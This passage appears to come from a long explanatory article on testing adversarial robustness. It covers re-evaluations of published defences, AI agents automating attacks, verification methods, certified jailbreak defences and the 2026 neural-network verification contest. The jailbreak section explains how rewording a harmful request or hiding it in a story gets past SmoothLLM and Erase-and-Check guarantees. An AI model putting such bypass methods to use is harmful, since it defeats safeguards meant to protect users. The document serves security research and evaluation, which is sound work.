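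Croce and Hein tested more defences with less effort on each, running AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 13 scored more than ten points below their published figures, including 8 that scored more than 30 points below. Of the nine results for models with a random component, seven fell by more than ten points. Some of the largest drops are listed below under the names of each defence's designers.

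| Defence | Images | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% |

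The first four have almost no robustness. The last two gave a more misleading picture of progress. A robust accuracy of 68.7% would have been a record in 2020, and no model on the RobustBench leaderboard reached that level until 2023. The true figure was lower than the 44.04% achieved by the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues.

Most of the 49 models lost fewer than ten points, though, and many of those were variants of adversarial training. So the field made real progress, but readers couldn't tell from the published figures which results to believe. The sample may also make the field look better than a complete one would, since some designers didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply their models.

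### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack isn't working properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step does better than many small ones | A longer search should do at least as well |
| An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access | Extra information should not make an attack weaker |
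| With no limit on the size of the change, some images still survive | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random guesses find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | Following the gradient should beat chance |
| A much larger budget brings no more successes | Extra room should make the attack easier |

The one-pixel example shows several of these signs. The gradient attack stays at 120 even with an unlimited budget, while a few random guesses would probably find a value that works. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, is a real case. It replaces each brightness value with a row of on-off switches, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Images built to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, so an attacker working from another network did better than one with full access. Athalye and colleagues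 then lowered it to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

A test can pass all five checks and still use a weak attack. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied detects attacks by adding noise to the image and watching how the network's scores change. They found no clear warning sign in the original tests, but they reduced the defence's detection rate from a reported 71.4% to zero by making the altered image produce the same scores as an ordinary image of another class.

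In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences once they have finished them. Running well-known attacks with default settings doesn't count, because researchers tuned those settings against older defences. Testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker like this. They later regretted not making that purpose clearer, and asked researchers not to cite their paper as support for that kind of test.

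Limiting the attacker's computing time does not make a network robust either. Athalye and colleagues consider a network that takes ten seconds to break just as weak as one that takes one second.

A tester can also get a false result from faulty software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, which compares attacks instead of defences. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and gave each attack the same number of queries to the network. For each network, they combined the best results of all the attacks into a single curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. An attack scores 100% if it matches that curve at every budget, and less the further it falls short.

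Auto-PGD, the method behind two of AutoAttack's four attacks, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts. A researcher with the weaker version could report a large gain in robustness even if the defence masked nothing. AttackBench can identify the weaker version, but it measures each attack against the best of those compared. If all of them miss a weakness, a poor attack can still get a high score.

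### Can AI systems do the re-testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. But *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. In tests on 24 defences, it found stronger attacks than AutoAttack.

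*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole job to language models. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the defence. The agent succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark directly tests the work experts do, and a program can check the result.

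To collect real defences, they started with 612,495 research papers and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They then picked out by hand 211 that had public code and differed meaningfully from one another. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, but they managed to run the defences from 46 papers. This gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. They added 24 textbook versions of published defences from a Google self-study course, written to be as simple as possible to analyse.

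In March 2025, the best agent on the real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defeated 11 of the 51 (21%). The best on the textbook versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 18 of the 24 (75%) but only 13% of the real ones. An agent's textbook score was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on real code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on most of the 51 real defences before it could attack them. It got 31 running in the form that the attack required, and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. None of the models defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version didn't have.

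By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had raised the best scores to 37% on the real defences and 87% on the textbook ones by combining several agents. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model they name on real defences, scored 30% and 79% respectively.

The published scores appear to stop there, and they probably understate what AI agents can do in late 2026. Most of the 2025 attempts failed on large, messy programs, which agents now handle much better. Evidence from a related task supports this. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with full access to the language models under attack devised attack algorithms that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested.

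Cheap automated attacks would change how far readers can trust a robustness claim. The early-2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, whereas a human expert may need days. Experts also have little reason to do this work because, as Carlini, Rando and colleagues point out, researchers seldom regard breaking one defence as a publishable contribution. Many published figures may therefore have stood only because nobody tried to lower them. If a tailored attack costs a few dollars, designers have no good excuse for leaving it out, and readers can reasonably discount a figure reported without one. Designers who include one still need to report the date and the name of the attacking model, because a stronger model may lower the figure a few months later.

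A failed automated attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When an agent gives up because a software library is out of date, we learn nothing about the defence. Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because some of the 51 defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving the agents an attack paper directly didn't help them much. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so an attack that defeats their version might not defeat the original.

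Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. But *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that several defences, especially those that restrict the system around the model, still protect against an automated attack that adapts to them.

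## What does a proof of robustness show, and how is it scored?

A correct proof of robustness covers every change to the input that the threat model allows, including changes nobody has thought of, so no later attack can overturn it. The usual score for such proofs is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's answer is correct and proven to stay the same under those changes. A network that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because one picture in ten is a cat.

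### Interval bounds

The simplest method of proof follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. As an example, take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, whose output is

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5

Many networks contain thousands of ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose the network answers "dog" if the output is positive, the original input is (0.5, 0.5), and the perturbation budget is 0.1. Each number in the input can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the goal is to prove that the output is positive for every such pair.

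| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7 |

The output is at least 0.1, so the answer is always "dog". A few additions and subtractions have covered infinitely many inputs.

With 0.7 in place of 0.5 in the formula, the same calculation gives a range from −0.1 to 0.5, which proves nothing because it includes both positive and negative values. But the output can't reach −0.1. That would require both x1 + x2 = 0.8, which is only possible when x1 = 0.4, and x1 − x2 = 0.2, which is only possible when x1 = 0.6. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two quantities as independent, although both depend on x1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make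 "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, but adds that they work well in practice.

These mistakes never lead to a false proof, because the calculated range always contains every value the output can take. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear bounds keep some of the connection between quantities. They limit each quantity by a formula in the inputs instead of by two numbers. In the example, x1 + x2 is always positive, so ReLU(x1 + x2) is just x1 + x2. The other ReLU is harder because x1 − x2 can have either sign. Between −0.2 and 0.2, however, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1, which joins its values at the two ends. Putting this line in place of the ReLU gives

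output ≥ (x1 + x2) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1) − 0.7 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.8

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0. This lower bound is better than the −0.1 from intervals. It proves that the output is never negative, but narrowly fails to prove that the output is always positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the remaining error:

- If x1 is at least x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) = x1 − x2 and the output is 2·x2 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1.
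- If x1 is less than x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0 and the output is x1 + x2 − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1.

The output is therefore positive in both cases, and the proof is finished.

Branch-and-bound applies this idea to whole networks. The verifier calculates a bound for all allowed inputs. If the bound isn't tight enough for a proof, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem in two, and bounds each part. It drops a part once it has a proof for it, and stops if it finds a counterexample. In a part where the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the network is an ordinary linear formula, so the verifier can settle the question exactly. Given enough time, the method therefore always reaches an answer. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 contest combined branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

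### Why exact verification can take so long

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by putting off the splits. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules, for example by giving a ReLU an output that doesn't match its input, and fixes these errors one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repeated fixes fail. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter for the property, so the program could ignore them. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) analyses Reluplex within the same general scheme and notes that Reluplex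 apparently has no rule for choosing the most promising part to work on next.

Such shortcuts don't help with every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can test the clause "a or b or c" with a single ReLU:

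1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. Other ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. With 50 clauses, the total can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. No known method can do this. The result is about the worst case, and real networks are often much easier. Verifier developers also use the construction to test their tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a test set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles, where the right answer is known in advance and any wrong answer reveals a bug.

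### Training networks to be verifiable

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the network as well as the verifier. Certified training produces networks for which simple bounds are accurate. Like adversarial training, it aims to make the loss small under the worst allowed change to each image. That worst loss lies between two values that are easy to get:

loss under an attack ≤ worst loss ≤ loss calculated from interval bounds

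Adversarial training reduces the value on the left. The worst loss may still be much higher, so a network can resist attacks without being provably robust. Certified training in its pure form reduces the value on the right. If that value is small enough, the worst loss must be small too, and the interval calculation proves it. But interval bounds greatly overestimate the worst loss at the start of training, so training has to push the network towards simple behaviour, which lowers its accuracy.

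MTL-IBP, a newer method, mixes the two:

training loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

The trainer picks α between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the network less accurate but easier to verify, so a weaker verifier is enough afterwards.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems showing that, for a given network, a similar one exists for which interval bounds work. This is encouraging in principle, but the construction would probably need a number of parts that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

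Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. They tested each network on 10,000 images and gave the verifier, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer network, and the wide version has more values in each layer. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

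| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
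| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out without producing an answer. At 1,000 seconds each, those checks alone would take one machine about 35 days.

The timeouts also make it hard to say which network is more robust. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's, partly because of timeouts. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to about 74.6%, and the ordinary one's from 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wide network may well be more robust.

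At 8/255 the verifier rarely times out, so the limits are close together and the verifier isn't the reason for the low scores. Neither network's robust accuracy can exceed 36.83%. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network of 2017 scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, and the current record, held by another network, is 75.28%. Attack scores are upper limits, so those two networks might be less robust than they look, but years of attacks have not brought their scores near 37%. Making a network provable therefore seems to reduce its actual robustness a lot at this budget. It also lowers clean accuracy, which is 57% here and 93.6% for the record holder.

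Progress at 2/255 also looks slow. The best method in the 2024 CTBENCH comparison had a certified accuracy of 64.41%, less than two points below the 2026 figure of 66.04%.

### Randomized smoothing

Branch-and-bound has to analyze a network's internals, which limits how large a network it can handle. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and adding noise to its input. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the technique began in computer vision, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to calculate its guarantee.

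The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels all the copies, and the most common label is the final answer. This combination of network, noise and vote is called the smoothed classifier. If a noisy copy gets the most common label with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

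R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The distance is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat" and 10% "dog". Then

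R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An attacker can change one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.64 of the brightness range, or all 3,072 values by about 3/255 of the range each, and the answer will still be "cat".

The formula works because a small shift in the image can change the vote by only a limited amount. The noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image form two overlapping clouds. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the network that would lose the most "cat" votes from the shift. For that network, moving the image by 0.32 lowers the share of "cat" votes from 90% to about 74%, and moving it by 0.64 lowers the share to 50%, where the two labels tie. Any other network with the same starting votes keeps at least as large a share, so the defender doesn't need to know the network's internal structure.

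To score a smoothed classifier, researchers choose a radius and count the test images it labels correctly with a certified radius R at least that large. More noise raises R for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

These guarantees are probabilistic because the defender has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose the network labels all 1,000 copies in a sample "cat". The defender can then be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. The chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong is at most one in a thousand. If the defender certifies 10,000 images this way, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

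Certifying a larger radius takes many more samples. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. For the proof to cover that distance with the same noise and confidence, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 27,000 noisy copies of the image.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it may be as easy to fool as before, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but runs the plain network to save time has no guarantee. Smoothed scores are hard to compare with branch-and-bound scores because they usually refer to different kinds of budget, and because a smoothed guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, while a branch-and-bound proof is meant to have none.

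### One image or a whole state space

All the image results above are local, meaning that each proof covers only the images close to one test image, so 10,000 test images need 10,000 proofs. Researchers would rather prove that a classifier recognises every picture of a cat, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values are pictures of cats. They prove local robustness instead, which requires only a labelled image and a perturbation budget.

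Engineers can often state what a controller should do over a wide range of inputs, because those inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It covers every distance from 250 to 400 feet and every speed of the network's own aircraft from 100 to 400 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved several properties over regions like this, including that the network reports no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.

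Some properties cover every state a system can be in. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems called cersyve, in which a second network marks some states of a controlled system as safe. The verifier has to prove two things about every marked state:

1. The state itself breaks no safety rule.
2. The controller's next action leads to another marked state.

If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state can never break a rule, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a statement about one image because it doesn't depend on the choice of test data.

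Proofs of this kind have so far been limited to small systems. The cersyve problems have two to six state variables and networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Having few inputs helps because the verifier can also split the input ranges. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so even halving each range would give 2^3072 boxes.

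A proof about a controller also depends on a model of the machine it controls. In another problem from the contest, the verifier has to prove that a controller is stable when flying a drone simulated by a small network, which was trained to imitate the drone's physics. A successful proof applies to the simulated drone, and engineers still have to show that the real one behaves closely enough like it.

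### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee against other changes, such as rotation, blur or a sticker on the object. Researchers can certify some of these, but they must first describe the change mathematically. For one set of problems in the contest, the designers trained a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The verifier has to prove that the classifier correctly identifies every image this network can produce from the allowed settings. Real slanted handwriting may look different, so the proof may not cover it.

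Another set deals with a robot's camera that moves slightly between pictures. Its designers give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Such movements are more realistic than independent changes to every pixel, but a real robot's camera shakes far more.

The property being proved may also be too weak. In one verification problem, a network finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. The verifier must prove that at least one box still identifies the right object after any allowed change to the picture. A network could meet that requirement and also report a pedestrian who isn't there, which might make a car brake for no reason. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't guarantee reliable vision.

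### Transformers and language models

Most of the methods above suit networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs or similar functions. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) calls certification mature for such networks. That describes the theory fairly, but the 2,994 timeouts show that computing time is still a problem. Language models are transformers, which have a different design, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

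The main difficulty is attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. An ordinary layer multiplies input-dependent values by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two input-dependent values, q and k, by each other. If both lie between −1 and 1, the usual linear upper bound on q × k is q − k + 1. This is exact when q = k = 1, but when q = 1 and k = −1, it gives 3 although the true product is −1. Another valid bound, k − q + 1, is exact there but gives 3 when q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1. A transformer does many such multiplications in every layer, so the errors build up and cause false alarms.

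Liu and colleagues reduce the error by combining the two bounds. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so the verifier can apply the well-tested methods for ReLUs to the combination. On most of 1,400 tasks, this gave more precise results than an earlier method, though it took longer. The models were small classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. The largest was TinyBERT, a compact language model.

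Ataei proves that the difficulty is fundamental. A transformer's attention consists of many separate units called heads, and certifying even one head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if each number that represents a token can vary within its own range. He also tested several methods separately on each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, changing the tokens that a head reads by up to 1% of their size. The table shows the typical gap between each method's bound and the highest output found, divided by the full range over which the output actually varied.

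| Method | Typical excess | Time per head |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 19.2 times the range | not given |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 2.17 times the range | 0.01 to 0.02 seconds |
| Ataei's method | 0.098 times the range | about 22 seconds |

An interval bound that overshoots by 19 times the output's actual change is useless. Ataei's bound is tight enough to be informative, but only for one head. He does not show how to extend it through successive layers, where errors would accumulate.

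In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed all of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. For each of 50 texts, they let every number in the tokens' internal representation change by up to 0.002 and checked whether the model's most likely next token could change. For 45 texts, none of the 19 other leading candidates could overtake it. When they included the model's full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the figure fell to 20.

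This is not a strict proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimated one error term by sampling and then doubled it as a safety margin. They found no counterexamples when they attacked the certified cases. The budget is also very small, at most about 7% of the distance from one token to the nearest other token, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing even a single word.

Real changes of wording have much larger effects. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. They verified individual layers of language models because verifiers don't yet scale to a full model. They built each layer's set of possible inputs from examples instead of carrying it through the earlier layers, so their proofs about single layers don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

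A more modest approach is to certify a small filter that screens a language model's input. Ladner and colleagues describe test problems for such filters, including one that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The designers generated many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A verifier can then prove that the filter correctly classifies every list in the box. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

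Other researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its safeguards forbid. The original method doesn't carry over directly because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* points out, tokens come from a fixed list, so adding a little bell-curve noise to a word has no clear meaning. SmoothLLM, one of the adapted methods, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the model's responses. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this family of defences theoretically.

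The Erase-and-Check method shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that a safety filter would catch and adds up to 20 meaningless tokens to the end to confuse the filter. The defender removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of those versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it.

The argument holds only if the attacker's text is at the end of the prompt and within the length limit. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines this weakness in both methods. SmoothLLM's guarantee requires the hostile text to be concentrated in a suffix that stops working after a limited number of character changes. An attacker who rewords the whole request or hides it in a story meets neither condition, which leaves only the protection the underlying model provides.

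## What do the yearly contests between verification tools show?

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so researchers also compare verifiers. They do this mainly through the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. Its results are fairly good evidence of which tools solve the most problems in a limited time, but much weaker evidence that the tools' proofs are correct. Its scores also can't be used to measure how fast the field is improving.

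### From submission to score

Each problem in the contest, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. For example, an instance may give a tool 100 seconds to decide whether a classifier labels one image correctly after every allowed change. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks in the spring, and the teams vote on them. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in 2026. The rest form a smaller extended track.

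Specifications come in a common text format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that the field has put fast algorithms ahead of language support. For example, the original format had no exact grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and some programs accepted files that others didn't. The format also had no sines or cosines, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark had to build part of the property into the network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe properties that involve several networks.

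Teams submit their tools in July, and the organisers run them on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types that cost the same, two with a graphics processor (GPU) and one with more ordinary processors instead. For each instance, a tool gets:

- 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample
- 0 points for running out of time, crashing or answering "unknown"
- −150 points for a wrong answer

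Tools get no extra points for being faster. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A negative total counts as zero. They then rank the tools by the sum of these scores over all benchmarks.

Suppose tool A gives 40 right answers and one wrong one, while tool B gives 30 right answers and no wrong ones. At 10 points for each right answer and a 150-point penalty for each wrong one, A has 250 points and B has 300. B scores 100 and A scores 250/300 × 100, or about 83, although A solved ten more instances. Nearly the same thing happened in 2026 on a benchmark of 60 instances, where α,β-CROWN got 59 right and one wrong and scored 83, while Vibecheck got 53 right and scored 100.

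One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so a tool gains from guessing only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. In practice the threshold is lower, because the organisers often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
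|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
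| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples and contributed to its poor result, so its 955 "wrong answers" are not all false proofs.

The penalty for wrong answers can change a tool's final ranking. On a benchmark of small text filters, NeuralSAT got 963 of 1,080 instances right and 86 wrong, which gave it −3,270 points and a score of zero. Without those penalties, it would have scored 89 on that benchmark and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

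Every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has. One instance is worth 8.3 points on the smallest benchmark, which has 12, and less than 0.1 on the text filters. More than half of α,β-CROWN's 65-point lead over Vibecheck came from a benchmark of 45 traffic-sign instances, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved anything on that benchmark, so the lead came more from better attacks than from better proofs.

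The teams also propose benchmarks, which could favour their own tools, but α,β-CROWN's win doesn't depend on this. Its team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. On those seven, the tool scored 644 points in total, against Vibecheck's 646, and it took full marks on all 17 of the others.

### A verifier written with AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person directed the work in ordinary language while an AI model wrote the code. Vibecheck combines several published methods with a fast branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. It came second in both tracks, and no one found a wrong answer among its results. An older tool from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 wrong answers.

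Vibecheck's result suggests that writing the code is no longer the main obstacle to building a verifier close to the best. It is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the same AI model, because Bak had worked on verifiers for years and is one of the contest's organisers. The methods were already published, and many of the benchmarks date from earlier contests, so the developers could test each new version against problems that other tools had already solved. The best hand-built tool still won, so the result isn't evidence that the AI model found a better approach than people had.

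### When nobody knows the right answer

For most instances, the organisers don't know in advance whether the property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the output breaks the property, every tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the proof counts as correct.

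A false proof can therefore earn full marks when counterexamples are hard to find. In 2026, this risk was clearest on a benchmark of 200 instances involving two small vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every instance where an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining instances may not reveal unsound tools. No other tool refuted any of ACT's answers, so ACT scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5. α,β-CROWN still won the track, missing 56 points overall, 38.5 of them on this benchmark.

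ACT may have a better method for transformers. But it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a tool's transformer results have been wrong before. In 2023, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but the proofs were unsound. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Marabou had passed the final step to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample existed where the researchers expected one.

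SobolBox earns points for proofs that its developer describes as unsound. It samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if nothing it finds comes close to breaking it. This search can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove the property. SobolBox earned points for 204 such answers in the regular track and tied for first place on two benchmarks. Most of the answers are probably right, since other tools proved many of the same properties. On a benchmark of image generators, though, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and had two answers marked wrong.

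### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, which makes counterexamples harder to check. To allow for this, the organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount. Suppose a network's output is 2x, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 0.5. The property is true, but if the organisers allow x to be off by 0.001, a tool can submit x = 0.5005, which gives 1.001. The organisers would then accept a counterexample to a property that another tool had correctly proved.

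Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is correct and tools that reported a proof lose points. If it breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points but no other tool loses any, so two contradictory answers can both earn full marks. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since a different computer might give a slightly different output.

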